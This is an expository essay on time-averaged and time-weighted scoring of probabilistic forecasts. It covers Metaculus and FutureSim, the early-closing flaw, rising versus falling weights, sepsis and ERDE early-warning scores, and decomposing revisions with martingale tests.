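Before 2024 the ranking used the plain average of Peer scores, which discouraged people from joining a question late. In an essay on its scoring choices, Metaculus considers a user who averages +20 over 40 questions and joins another halfway through. If the user averages +20 again over the remaining half, the time-averaged score for that question is +10, and the plain average falls to 19.8. Dividing the total score by total coverage instead gives 810/40.5, which is still 20, if the user had full coverage on the first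 40 questions.

Users can often score well by copying the crowd's combined forecast, which beats most of the crowd's members. Many tournament questions therefore begin with a *hidden period*, when nobody can see the combined forecast, and Metaculus may let this period count for half or all of a question's coverage. Metaculus also computes *spot scores*, which use only the forecast standing at one moment, by default when the crowd's forecast becomes visible.

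Metaculus averages scores over time because it wants users to revise their forecasts and so give its readers up-to-date probabilities. But it acknowledges in the same essay that a user who judged a question well and then forgot about it may get a poor score, which makes it "harder to measure and reward superior judgment". A spot score avoids this problem. The remedies the staff considered included ranking users by their last forecast in the hidden period, or by their forecast standing when 10% of a question's life had passed. Both would reward early judgment without requiring users to follow the news for months.

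### FutureSim's time-weighted score

The replay of past news in *FutureSim* includes what its designers call a time-weighted score. The name suggests that some days weigh more than others, but all of them weigh the same. It is an ordinary time average, except that higher is better and the total runs over all questions:

Time-weighted score = 100 × Σ over questions of (1/T) × (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_T)

Sₜ is 1 minus the Brier score in its doubled form on day t, or 0 if the agent has not yet submitted a forecast.

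FutureSim's questions don't list possible answers, so agents must supply both the candidates and their probabilities. One question, open from December 24, 2025, asked who would be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister. The answer, which the replay revealed on March 6, was Balendra Shah. Suppose an agent had given Shah 0.5 and a rival 0.3. Its daily score would be 1 − 0.5² − 0.3² = 0.66. If the agent held that forecast for all 72 days, the question would add 66 points to its total. If it entered the same forecast with 18 days to go, the question would add 16.5.

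On a yes/no question, scoring silence as zero is harsher than treating it as an even split between the two answers, which would score 0.5. An open-ended question has no even split to use as a default, and the zero corresponds to putting no probability on any answer. The designers prove that an agent with correct beliefs expects a daily score equal to the sum of the squares of its probabilities, which is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 in the example above. This sum can never be negative, so such an agent can't expect to lose by forecasting early. But a confidently wrong agent can score below zero, and each extra day it holds such a forecast lowers its total.

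The agents' instructions describe this time-weighted score and set maximising it as the goal. They also include guidance that earlier forecasts matter and that revising helps when new evidence appears. The main results, though, give the agents' accuracy on each date rather than their time-averaged scores.

### Why fixed weights keep the average proper

The Brier score for a single forecast is strictly proper. An average of daily Brier scores is also strictly proper as long as the evaluator fixes the weights in advance, because a forecaster then can't gain an advantage on one day by reporting dishonestly on another.

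Let wₜ be the weight of day t, with every weight positive and all of them adding up to 1. For a plain average, each is 1/T. Let qₜ be the forecaster's belief on day t, given everything the forecaster knows by then. By the identity used earlier for the Brier score, the expected contribution of that day is

wₜ × [(pₜ − qₜ)² + qₜ(1 − qₜ)]

On day t, the forecaster controls only pₜ, which appears in no other day's term. The forecast doesn't influence the event or the news, so it can't change later beliefs either. The forecaster therefore gets the best total by minimizing each day's term separately, which requires pₜ = qₜ every day.

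The proof doesn't require equal weights, so an evaluator can make early or late days count for more without giving anyone a reason to misreport. But it does require that a day's weight not depend on how the question turns out. Metaculus compares a year-long question to a separate question for each day, and notes that the evaluator must at least set the weights of those questions beforehand.

### Questions that close early

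Many questions are about whether an event will happen before a deadline. Such a question closes as soon as the event happens, or at the deadline if it doesn't. Dividing by the number of days the question was actually open breaks the condition, because that number depends on the outcome.

Suppose a question is scheduled to stay open for two days. The event has a 0.2 chance of happening on day 1 and, if it doesn't happen then, a 0.25 chance of happening on day 2. The probability that it happens at all is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, so an honest forecaster starts day 1 with a forecast of 0.4.

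If the event happens on day 1, the question closes and the forecast from day 1 makes up the whole score. In every other case the question lasts two days and that forecast makes up half of it. The three possibilities are:

- The event happens on day 1, with probability 0.2. The day-1 forecast p has a weight of 1 and an error of (1 − p)².
- The event happens on day 2, with probability 0.2. The weight is 1/2 and the error is again (1 − p)².
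- The event never happens, with probability 0.6. The weight is 1/2 and the error is p².

The expected cost of the day-1 forecast is therefore

0.2(1 − p)² + 0.1(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.3p²

This is smallest at p = 0.5, so a forecaster who believes 0.4 does better by reporting 0.5. If the question remains open on day 2, the forecaster's belief is 0.25, and reporting it honestly is still best. The expected scores, including day 2, are as follows.

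| Average taken over | Reports 0.4 on day 1 | Reports 0.5 on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Days actually open | 0.231 | 0.225 |
| Scheduled two days | 0.195 | 0.200 |

In the second row, the evaluator fixes this by always dividing by the scheduled length and adding nothing to the sum for days after an early close. Day 1 then has a weight of 1/2 whether or not the question closes early. Its expected contribution to the score is half of 0.4(1 − p)² + 0.6p², so the best report is again 0.4. Adding nothing for the remaining days amounts to assuming that everyone would have given the right answer once it was known.

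The distortion can be much larger than in this example. If a forecaster believes q, and the day's weight averages a when the answer is Yes and b when it is No, the best report is

qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

The best report equals the forecaster's true belief only if the forecast gets the same weight whether or not the event happens. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, work through an event with a 10% chance of happening in two weeks and, after that, no chance of happening in the rest of the year. The first forecast gets the full weight of 1 if the event happens, but only 2/52 if it doesn't. The best report is therefore 0.74, more than seven times the true belief. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who reports 0.74 expects a score of 0.026, compared with 0.081 for one who reports honestly.

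The inflated forecasts come at the start of the open period, where an evaluator would look for foresight. If the event happens soon, a forecaster who exaggerated its probability at the outset seems to have seen it coming, and that success counts in full, but if nothing happens, months of easy and accurate forecasts dilute the mistake. On questions where an early close would mean No, the incentive is reversed and early forecasts are too low.

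This flaw matters even if nobody deliberately exploits the formula. Sempere and Lawsen point out that people who happen to exaggerate will rise in the rankings, and that others may learn to exaggerate by treating their own scores as feedback. Their example is a question on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open about whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand by April 2021. They thought the crowd's initial probability was far too high, as one would expect from the flaw. But one question is weak evidence, since a crowd can overestimate the chance of a resignation for many other reasons.

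### How platforms deal with early closing

When Sempere and Lawsen examined them in 2021, Good Judgment Open and other sites that run on Cultivate Labs software averaged Brier scores over the days a question was actually open. ACE did the same. Merkle and Hartman give the example of a question on military conflict between China and North Korea in 2014. Teams forecast each day until a conflict broke out or the year ended, and the official formula divides by the number of days the question was open.

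Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the winning team, told Sempere and Lawsen that it had raised the problem with IARPA during ACE, but that the other participants had voted not to correct it. The company's private platform for superforecasters uses a proper scoring rule.

This flaw may have inflated some well-known results from the tournament. Part of the winning team's method was to *extremize*, or push the crowd's combined forecast closer to 0 or 1. The flawed average can reward that even when the original forecast was right. In one of Sempere and Lawsen's examples, an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of the open period and no chance afterwards. Reporting 75% instead of 60% improves the expected score from 0.168 to 0.150, although it would worsen a proper score. But they guess that the effect on the tournament was small. By the team's own figures, the superforecasters'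 median forecast was 35% to 72% more accurate than any other research team's, so an illegitimate gain of 10% or 20% would not account for the team's lead.

Metaculus averages scores over a question's scheduled length and gives everyone a score of 0 from the day the question resolves until the day it was due to close. It calls this "score truncation", confusingly, since Sempere and Lawsen use "truncate" for the opposite practice. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of Alex, who has a 20% chance of failing a performance review this week and being fired immediately, and otherwise has a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. The honest forecast that Alex will be fired is 24% this week and 5% for the remaining 51 weeks. If the site averaged only over the time the question was open, an honest forecaster would have an expected Baseline score of +36, and one who said 99% in the first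 week would have +68. When the site averages over the scheduled length, the honest forecaster's expected score is +56 and the exaggerator's is +48.

Users find the correction hard to accept because a correct early forecast can earn very few points. Someone who gives 99% to an event that happens two weeks into a year-long question has a Baseline score of about +99 for those two weeks but a final score of less than +4. The correction also shrinks Brier scores. If the ten-day question in Case 1 had been due to run for 40 days, A's score would be 0.010 and B's 0.044, so A's lead would fall from 0.135 to 0.034. Because lower Brier scores are better, forecasters whose questions happen to close early will look more accurate than others. An evaluator who uses the correction should compare people only on the same questions, or measure each score against a benchmark corrected in the same way.

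FutureSim has a different version of this problem. Its agents can see each question's resolution date from the start, so they know how many days the average will cover, and the weights are fixed. But the designers used hindsight to move each date to the earliest day on which public evidence settled the answer. If a question asks about an event before the end of March and its listed resolution date is in early March, an agent may be able to infer that something happened.

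Even with a correct formula for each question, rankings can mislead if the evaluator adds up results before all the questions have resolved. The Medals FAQ gives an example of ten questions, each with an even chance of resolving Yes this week and otherwise due to resolve No in five years. An optimist forecasts 99% on all of them. If five resolve Yes, the optimist has a mean Brier score of 0.0001 on the resolved questions after a week, and a forecaster who correctly said 50% has 0.25. After five years, when the other five have resolved No, a single 99% forecast on each question gives a mean score of 0.49, while the 50% forecasts still average 0.25. Metaculus therefore assigns each question to a ranking period by its scheduled closing date and leaves it there even if it closes early, so the optimist's early successes count in the same ranking as the later failures.

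## Should early errors or late errors count for more?

A plain time average counts an error on the first day as much as an error on the last. An evaluator who wants to measure foresight may think this is wrong. Late errors could count for more because late forecasts are easier to get right, but there is also a case for giving early errors more weight, since early forecasts are more useful.

Either change turns the average into a *time-weighted Brier score*, which multiplies each day's Brier score by a weight wₜ:

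Time-weighted Brier score = [w₁(p₁ − y)² + … + w_T(p_T − y)²] / (w₁ + … + w_T)

An evaluator can make early days count for more by using weights that fall over time, or late days by using weights that rise. The score is strictly proper in both cases, provided the evaluator fixes the weights in advance.

### The case for late days

Schuler and colleagues require each day's error to count for more than the previous day's, because they regard a late error as a failure at an easier task. They admit that this ranks a forecaster who is right only late above one who is right only early, which may seem counterintuitive. They concede that forecasting sometimes gets harder with time, when people have too much information or mistake noise for news, but they cite evidence that accuracy usually improves.

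Each of the four proposed weight curves suits a different pattern of news. The table shows how each would distribute the weight over a 90-day question. Equal weights would put 50% of the total on the first 45 days and 1.1% on the last day.

| Weight on day t | Example of a suitable question | Days 1–45 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: t | A share price at the end of trading | 25% | 2.2% |
| Square root: √t | An election result during the count | 36% | 1.7% |
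| Logistic: 1/(1 + e^−(t − T/2)) | A takeover announced before the question's scheduled end | 2% | 2.2% |
| Exponential: e^t | A match that stays goalless until the last minute | 0% | 63% |

The linear and square-root curves are fairly mild. The logistic curve gives almost no weight to the first half of the open period, and the exponential curve puts 95% of the weight on the last three days, so it is nearly the same as scoring only the last forecast.

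An evaluator could instead set the weights afterwards, for example by counting the newspaper reports on each day. Schuler and colleagues advise against this because forecasters should know their incentives beforehand. Setting the weights afterwards could also make the score improper, because news coverage may depend on the outcome. Suppose an attack would bring a rush of late reports, so that day 1 gets 5% of the weight if the attack happens and 10% if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance of an attack is 0.2 would do best to report 0.11 on day 1.

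Rising weights also worsen the flaw in averages that cover only the days a question was open. With linear weights, day 1's share of the average is 92 times as large on a question that closes after 10 days as on one that runs for 100, compared with 10 times as large with equal weights.

Three of the four researchers had earlier argued for giving more credit to early success. In *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020) argued that predicting a year's industry sales to within 1% is a greater achievement 365 days before the figure is published than 5 days before. By the same reasoning, a 10% error is worse at 5 days than at 365. Their score used square-root weights and gave anyone without a forecast on a given day the worst possible score for that day.

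One of their examples is a two-day question that resolves Yes. One person forecasts 0.25 on both days, and another forecasts nothing on day 1 and 0.25 on day 2. They wanted the first person to rank higher for at least attempting the harder day. Their 2020 score, where lower is better, does this by giving the first person 0.56 and the second 0.74. Their 2025 score uses linearly rising weights and penalizes a missing day as if the forecast had been 0.5. It gives them 0.56 and 0.46, which reverses the ranking. The reward for starting early therefore came from the harsh penalty for missing days, not from the rising weights.

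### A simulation with one kind of ability

To find out which score measures foresight best, Schuler and colleagues simulated forecasting tournaments in which they knew each forecaster's true ability. Each tournament had 200 forecasters and 10 yes/no questions, all open for 90 days. Forecasters could start late for strategic reasons or for other reasons, such as lack of time. Schuler and colleagues combined low and high levels of each kind of delay with the four patterns of news, which made 16 conditions, and ran 1,000 trials of each.

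A simulated forecaster's average probability for the correct answer on day t is

1 / (1 + e^−λ(θ − δ + τₜ))

Here θ is the forecaster's ability, δ is the question's difficulty, τₜ is how much the news accumulated by day t helps, and λ sets how much these three matter on the question. On a question with λ = 1 and δ = 1, a forecaster of average ability (θ = 0) starts at 0.27 and reaches 0.73 once τ has grown from 0 to 2. A more able forecaster (θ = 1) starts at 0.50 and reaches 0.88.

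The simulated forecasters also differ in how noisy their forecasts are, how late they start and how often they revise. But θ governs accuracy both early and late in the open period, so no simulated forecaster reads early evidence well and late evidence badly, or the reverse. The results can therefore show which score best recovers general forecasting ability, but not which one separates early judgment from quick correction. The researchers also didn't test weights that fall over time.

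Within those limits, all the scores that accounted for missing days tracked ability better on average than the one that left them out, and their averages differed little from one another. The linear, square-root and logistic weights gave more consistent results across trials than equal weights with the same even-odds charge. Matching the weight curve to the actual pattern of news made little difference, which weakens the case for having weights follow the growth of evidence.

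The weighted scores' advantage depended on the assumption that better forecasters delay less. In the main simulation, ability had a correlation of about −0.5 with each kind of delay. When the researchers set the correlations between forecasters' traits to zero, the three weighted scores lost their advantage, even over the score that ignored missing days. They attribute this to the weighted scores' use of delays as evidence of ability, which only adds noise if delay and ability are unrelated. Late starts may well be a sign of low ability in real tournaments too, but people also start late because they are busy.

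### Four years of tournament forecasts

Schuler and colleagues then applied the scores to the Good Judgment Project's records from 2011 to 2015, which contain 414,168 scores for 9,694 forecasters on 498 questions. They used regression coefficients, which they interpret much like correlations, to measure how closely the scores agreed. The coefficient between linear rising weights and equal weights with the even-odds charge was 0.99, not significantly different from 1. The coefficients between the score that leaves out missing days and each of the others were only 0.63 to 0.69.

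In practice, how missing days were treated mattered much more than the rising weights, which had almost no effect. One likely reason is that the average participant revised only once per question, and a forecast that never changes gets the same score under any weights. The weights could matter more for forecasters who revise often, such as AI agents that forecast every day.

The main evidence for making linear weights the default comes from the superforecasters. Working in a team of superforecasters was associated with better scores on every measure, most strongly with linear weights, at −0.85 (lower scores are better). The association was weaker by 0.07 with equal weights and the even-odds charge, and by 0.29 when missing days were left out. Schuler and colleagues conclude that linear weights identify people with superior foresight better than the alternatives.

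But Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) write that the project identified superforecasters solely by their performance rank at the end of each forecasting season, which in the prediction polls meant their accuracy, measured by Brier scores. Their later success shows that accuracy persists, but it doesn't show that they had foresight as distinct from diligence. Selecting them this way doesn't explain why the gap widens under linear weights, since the original scores left out missing days. But penalizing those days accounts for roughly three quarters of the widening, and the rest is what one would expect if superforecasters were especially good at keeping their forecasts up to date.

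The results for training and teamwork are more surprising. The project had randomly assigned some participants to a short course in probability or to teams, and earlier research found that both improved accuracy. Schuler and colleagues also found a small improvement with the score that leaves out missing days, but no significant effect with any other score. They suggest that courses and team meetings take time and so delay forecasts. If so, part of the benefit reported earlier may have come from forecasting later, when the questions were easier. This explanation remains a conjecture. Their strict correction for multiple comparisons would also make a small effect easy to miss.

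None of this favours late weights in particular, because the training and teamwork effects also disappeared under equal weights once missing days counted.

### The case for early days

The two-forecaster example shows how the direction of the weights can affect the results. Forecaster A gives a probability of 0.8 throughout. Forecaster B moves from 0.5 to 0.99 when decisive news arrives, which is on day 8 in Case 1 and day 2 in Case 2. The rising weights go from 1 to 10, and the falling weights go from 10 to 1.

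| | A, both cases | B, Case 1 | B, Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising weights (late days count for more) | 0.040 | 0.127 | 0.005 |
| Equal weights | 0.040 | 0.175 | 0.025 |
| Falling weights (early days count for more) | 0.040 | 0.223 | 0.046 |

A wins Case 1 whatever the weights, but wins Case 2 only if the weights fall over time. Even then A wins narrowly, because it needs about 16% of the weight to come before the news and the falling weights put 18% on day 1. If the question ran for 12 days instead of ten, with the news still on day 2, B would win. An evaluator who wants early judgment to decide the ranking would need weights that fall more steeply, or could score only the first forecast.

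The practical argument for falling weights is that many decisions can't wait. The planner who must choose on day 1 whether to buy protection can't use B's excellent forecast on day 2. Late accuracy is also easy to achieve. In the test by Yang and colleagues, some predictions came less than three hours before the outcome, and markets on live sports can stay open during the match. Someone who checks the score in the final minutes can give a nearly perfect forecast without having had a view beforehand.

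This is also a problem for the argument from easier tasks. If late errors should count for more because the task is easier by then, late successes should count for less, yet rising weights make both count for more. In Case 2, B's initial error barely affects its score under rising weights because B then spends nine days repeating known news.

Schuler and colleagues anticipate the objection about decisions and reply that only early forecasts based on real foresight lead to consistently better decisions, since lucky early hits will be followed by unlucky misses. They add that managers often reverse good decisions because of later, worse forecasts. Both points are fair, but luck also evens out over many questions under falling weights. An overconfident early forecast has a worse expected score than an honest one, and falling weights increase the penalty for that error.

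Luck does mean that early skill takes more questions to detect. If the evidence on day 1 supports 0.8, A leads B by an average of 0.09 that day, but the lead on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.24, so it takes about 28 independent questions for the average lead to reach twice its standard error. Once the news supports 0.99, a forecaster who moves to 0.99 leads one who stays at 0.8 by only 0.036 on average, but the standard deviation is only 0.038, so about five questions are enough.

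The dispute depends largely on whether early and late accuracy come from the same ability. If they do, as in the simulation, it makes sense to rely on the days that reveal that ability with the least noise, which are often the late ones. If they don't, rising weights precisely measure an ability other than early judgment. Atanasov and colleagues found that frequent revisers had better last forecasts but no better first ones, which suggests that the abilities are at least partly separate.

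### Adjusting for difficulty directly

Both of the 2020 note's intuitions about sales forecasts can be right, because a good forecast is more impressive when the task is hard, and a bad forecast is less excusable when the task is easy. But no set of weights can account for both, because a weight multiplies success and failure alike. An evaluator can account for both by subtracting a benchmark score. Suppose other forecasters have an average Brier score of 0.20 on the first day and 0.02 on the last. Someone who scores 0.10 on both days beats them by 0.10 on the first day and loses to them by 0.08 on the last.

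*FutureSim* includes a score of this kind for runs with several agents. Like Metaculus' Peer score, it takes each agent's daily score, subtracts the average for the other agents that have a standing forecast, and gives every day equal weight. If no other agent has a forecast, it subtracts nothing. The weakness is that the result depends on the other agents, so if they all overlook the same early evidence, none of them is penalized for it.

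An evaluator who has adjusted for difficulty can still give early errors more weight, but only to reflect how much more useful early forecasts are to their users.

### Paying for lead time in sepsis alarms

Medical researchers have designed a score that rewards early warning. *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from the records of more than 60,000 intensive-care patients. Every hour, each algorithm had to output either an alarm or no alarm. The organisers wanted alarms six to twelve hours before onset, because late treatment can kill while false alarms waste resources and make staff stop trusting the system.

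Let h be the number of hours from onset, negative before it and positive after it. With the parameter values listed in *Early prediction of onset of sepsis in Clinical Setting* (2024), a later study that used the same score, the points for a patient who develops sepsis are:

- Alarm: −0.05 if h is below −12, then (h + 12)/6 up to h = −6, then (3 − h)/9 up to h = 3.
- Silence: 0 up to h = −6, then −2(h + 6)/9 up to h = 3.

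For a patient who never develops sepsis, an alarm costs 0.05 and silence costs nothing.

| Hours from onset | Alarm | Silence | Gain from alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| −24 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| −9 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −6 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.33 | −1.33 | 1.67 |
| +3 | 0 | −2.00 | 2.00 |

This early-warning score gives its largest reward for an alarm six hours before onset, but the gain from raising an alarm instead of staying silent keeps growing until three hours after onset. In any single hour, then, an error is penalised more the later it comes. Starting early still earns more overall because the score adds up the points from every hour. An algorithm that raises the alarm every hour from 12 hours before onset to 3 hours after earns 7.5 points, one that starts at onset gets −2.7, and one that never raises it gets −10.

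The organisers add up the points for all patients and rescale the total:

Normalised score = (total − total for permanent silence) / (best possible total − total for permanent silence)

A perfect algorithm scores 1 and a permanently silent one 0.

Under this scheme, a model can score well despite many false alarms. If a patient is either at the onset of sepsis or will never develop it, an alarm raises the expected score once the chance of sepsis exceeds about 3%, because a miss lowers the score by 1.67 and a false alarm by 0.05. Hammoud, Ramakrishnan and Henry (2019), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis Using Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, examined this effect in their own entry, which came sixth. At the alarm threshold that gave the highest score on one of their evaluation sets, the model raised an alarm at some point for 45% of the patients who never had sepsis. Among patients who did have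 sepsis, the median first alarm came 27 hours before onset, well before the rewarded window.

They attribute the premature alarms to the scoring function. The hour of onset counts 33 times as much as any hour more than 12 hours before it, so a model scores higher if it raises many premature alarms to slightly improve its chance of being right at onset. The penalty for very early alarms is so small that the score ends up encouraging them.

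High scores also failed to carry over to a new hospital system. The winning team scored about 0.43 on patients from each of the two systems that had supplied training data, but −0.12 on a third, where never raising an alarm would have scored higher. The other teams in the top five also scored below zero there. Reyna and colleagues also used a standard measure of how well an algorithm separates patients with and without sepsis across all possible alarm thresholds. Teams that did well on that measure in one system generally did well in the others, so the problem may lie more in choosing when to raise the alarm than in recognising risk.

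Weighting septic and healthy patients differently makes sense for alarms, because raising an alarm is a decision with consequences. But it would distort probability forecasts, as any weighting that depends on the outcome does. If a Brier score used weights of 1.67 for patients at onset and 0.05 for patients who never develop sepsis, a forecaster who believed the chance of onset was 3% would get the best expected score by reporting about 50%.

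The 2024 sepsis study reports the share of patients flagged, the false positive rate and the median warning time alongside its normalised score of 0.494. Readers can use these figures to tell whether a good score came from useful warnings or from flagging nearly everyone.

### Final decisions and the ERDE measure

Some conditions have no recorded onset from which to count back. Losada, Crestani and Parapar (2017), in *eRISK 2017*, ran a test in which programs read social media users' posts in order and tried to identify those who had said they had a diagnosis of depression. Their measure, *ERDE* (early risk detection error), counts how many posts a program has read before it decides. With k posts read, the cost for one user is:

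- Correctly flagged as depressed: 1 − 1/(1 + e^(k − o))
- Depressed but not flagged: 1
- Wrongly flagged: 0.1296, about the share of depressed users in the test
- Correctly left unflagged: 0

Lower scores are better. The evaluator chooses o, the number of posts at which the penalty for a correct flag reaches one half. With o = 5, the penalty is 0.02 after one post, 0.5 after five and 0.99 after ten, when a correct flag scores hardly better than a missed case. With o = 50, the same rise happens around the fiftieth post.

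A decision in this test was final, unlike a standing forecast. A program couldn't withdraw a flag it had raised after a few ambiguous posts, even if later posts suggested the flag was wrong, but waiting for those posts lost it nearly all the credit for being right. The low setting of o therefore encourages programs to decide too early. If a program could decide after a single post, flagging every user immediately, without reading the post, would give a mean penalty of 0.115, compared with 0.130 for flagging nobody.

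In the test, the organisers released each user's posts in ten batches. The depressed users had written about 360 posts on average, so the first batch for a typical user contained far more than five posts. Most correct flags therefore came too late to earn much under o = 5, and flagging nobody would have scored nearly as well as the best entry. It would have scored 12.97%, and only two of the 30 entries did better, the best with 12.70%. That entry found 46% of the depressed users, and 69% of its flags were correct. The best entry under o = 50 found 79% of the depressed users, but only 48% of its flags were correct.

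## Can a record be split into first judgment and later revisions?

Weights shift credit between early and late days, but they still produce a single number. An evaluator can instead keep the plain time average and split it into two parts, one for the first forecast and one for later revisions, to see how much each contributed to the score.

### Splitting the score

Without revisions, the time average is just the score of the first forecast, L₀. A revision replaces the old daily score with a new one on every remaining day. It therefore changes the average by the difference between the two scores, times the share of the open period that is left. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be the scores after each revision, and s₁, s₂ and so on the shares left when each revision takes effect. Then

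Time-averaged Brier score = L₀ + s₁(L₁ − L₀) + s₂(L₂ − L₁) + …

The split is exact, and it works for the log score too. In Case 1, Forecaster B starts at 0.5, which scores 0.25, and moves to 0.99 on day 8 with three of the ten days left. The revision cuts the daily score by almost 0.25, which lowers the average by about 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, to about 0.175. The table adds Forecaster F, who starts at 0.2, on the wrong side of 0.5, and then reacts to the news exactly as B does.

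| | First forecast | Revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, both cases | 0.040 | 0 | 0.040 |
| B, Case 1 | 0.250 | −0.075 | 0.175 |
| B, Case 2 | 0.250 | −0.225 | 0.025 |
| Ideal, Case 1 | 0.040 | −0.012 | 0.028 |
| F, Case 1 | 0.640 | −0.192 | 0.448 |

The gain from revision depends on how far off the first forecast was and how early the news came, so the two columns don't separate foresight from skill at revising. In Case 1, F gains the most from revision because it had the worst start and so the most to correct. The ideal forecaster read the same news and reached the same probability on the same day, yet gained less than a sixth as much as B. B gains three times as much from revising in Case 2 as in Case 1 only because the news came sooner.

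The first forecast's score and the total score are both strictly proper, but forecasters can inflate the revision part by opening with a forecast they don't believe, so a prize for that part alone would give them a reason to start badly. The split is useful for tracking where a score came from, but to measure skill at revising, an evaluator also needs to know how much a good revision should gain.

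### What a correct revision should gain

Suppose each forecast pₜ is the correct probability of Yes given everything the forecaster knows on day t. Tomorrow's forecast may be higher or lower, but on average it must equal today's. If the forecaster expected it to be higher on average, today's forecast would already be too low. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*:

E[pₜ₊₁ | what the forecaster knows on day t] = pₜ

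To find the expected gain from a revision, write today's error as the revision plus tomorrow's error and square both sides:

(y − pₜ)² = (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)² + (y − pₜ₊₁)² + 2(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)(y − pₜ₊₁)

The last term averages zero, because tomorrow's forecast will be correct given what the forecaster knows by then, including the size of the revision. That leaves

Expected fall in the Brier score = expected squared revision

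For example, suppose the news on day 8 will support either 0.99 or 0.01. The ideal forecaster's 0.8 is correct if the chance of good news is about 0.81. The revision will then be +0.19 with probability 0.81 or −0.79 with probability 0.19, so the average squared revision is 0.15. The expected Brier score also falls by 0.15, from 0.16 to 0.01. If B knows less, and the two kinds of news are equally likely given what B knows, B will revise by 0.49 either way and the expected Brier score will fall by 0.24. Both forecasters revise perfectly, and B improves more only because B started with less information.

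An evaluator can therefore subtract the squared revision from the actual fall in the score. By the equation above, the remainder is

Surplus = 2 × (new forecast − old forecast) × (outcome − new forecast)

The surplus averages zero over many questions when forecasts are correct. A positive average means that forecasters moved in the right direction but not far enough, and a negative one means that they moved too far. If the news supports a probability of 0.9, a forecaster who moves only from 0.5 to 0.6 has an expected surplus of 2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.06, and one who jumps from 0.5 to 0.99 has an expected surplus of 2 × 0.49 × (−0.09) ≈ −0.09. The surplus on a single question is weak evidence, since a correct revision can easily move away from the outcome.

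### Comparing movement with uncertainty

A related test needs only the forecasts themselves. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 2021, compare how much people change their minds with how much more certain they become. They define

Movement = (p₂ − p₁)² + (p₃ − p₂)² + … + (p_T − p_T₋₁)²

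Uncertainty reduction = p₁(1 − p₁) − p_T(1 − p_T)

If the forecasts form a martingale, movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average. For one revision, movement minus uncertainty reduction equals (2pₜ − 1)(pₜ − pₜ₊₁). The first factor depends only on today's forecast, and the second averages zero given that forecast.

Their example is someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and forecasts whether both will land heads. The forecast starts at 0.25. If the first toss is heads, the forecast rises to 0.5 and then goes to 1 or 0, for a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to 0 and stays there, for a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875. The initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, also 0.1875, and it falls to 0 by the end.

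Excess movement means forecasts tend to drift back towards 0.5, and too little movement means they tend to drift away. In Augenblick and Rabin's models, people move too much if they overreact to new evidence or forget old evidence. They move too little if they underreact, or if they read new evidence as support for what they already believe. In one simulation, the forecaster saw 20 signals, each with a 75% chance of being right. Treating each signal as 25% stronger than it was produced 27% too much movement, and treating it as 25% weaker produced 27% too little. Letting a quarter of the accumulated evidence fade at each step produced 144% too much movement.

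A single record can show excess movement only if the movement is extreme. For a correct forecaster who starts at 0.5, the chance of a total movement above 2.07 is at most 5%. Someone who kept swinging between 0.3 and 0.7 would pass that limit after thirteen swings. No single record can show that a forecaster moved too little. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening on each of 69 days, so that the correct forecast starts at 0.5. If the event never happens, the forecast slides to zero in steps of 0.01 or less, and the total movement is only 0.004 instead of the expected 0.25. The forecasts are still correct, because sudden jumps in the cases where the event happens bring the average up to 0.25.

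Random noise in the answers also counts as movement. If a person's daily answers vary around the right probability with a standard deviation of 0.05, the noise adds an expected 0.005 of movement a day. Over 80 days that comes to 0.4, more than the total movement expected from a correct forecaster who started at 0.5. An evaluator who asks for a fresh probability every day should expect some excess movement from noise alone.

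Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 forecasts by 3,408 people on 291 world events, collected by the Good Judgment Project. Movement exceeded uncertainty reduction by 20%. They calculated that noise could explain this only if it gave answers near 0.5 a standard deviation of 0.13, which they considered implausible. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of the year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second, so it seems to be a stable habit. Prices on Betfair, a betting exchange, moved only about 5% too much during sports matches, and about 1% once the researchers removed very small trades.

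The test has two gaps when used to tell foresight from quick correction. It can't detect when a forecaster missed news, because someone who never saw a piece of evidence can still revise correctly on everything else. It also doesn't measure speed. If decisive news comes out on day 2, a forecaster who reacts on day 8 has the same movement and the same uncertainty reduction as one who reacts at once.

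Excess movement doesn't prove that the revisions were at fault, either. Suppose someone first forecasts 0.9 when the evidence supports only 0.7, and holds that forecast until the outcome. The initial uncertainty is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, but the expected movement is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. All the excess comes from overconfidence in the first forecast.

### Small steps and good starts

Atanasov and colleagues studied which revision habits are associated with accuracy. They randomly divided each person's questions into two halves, measured the habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this with 50 different divisions. The number of forecasts people made per question was almost perfectly stable, with a correlation of 0.98 between halves. The correlation was 0.79 for average revision size and 0.75 for accuracy.

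The table shows how the Brier score changes, in standard deviations, when a habit is one standard deviation stronger. A negative number means better accuracy.

| Habit | First forecast | Last forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting more often | +0.007 | −0.181 |
| Making larger revisions | +0.121 | +0.044 |
| Re-entering the same forecast | +0.030 | +0.045 |

When the researchers divided each open period into thirds, larger revisions went with worse scores in the first two but not in the last. That fits the idea that small revisions are a sign of a good first judgment.

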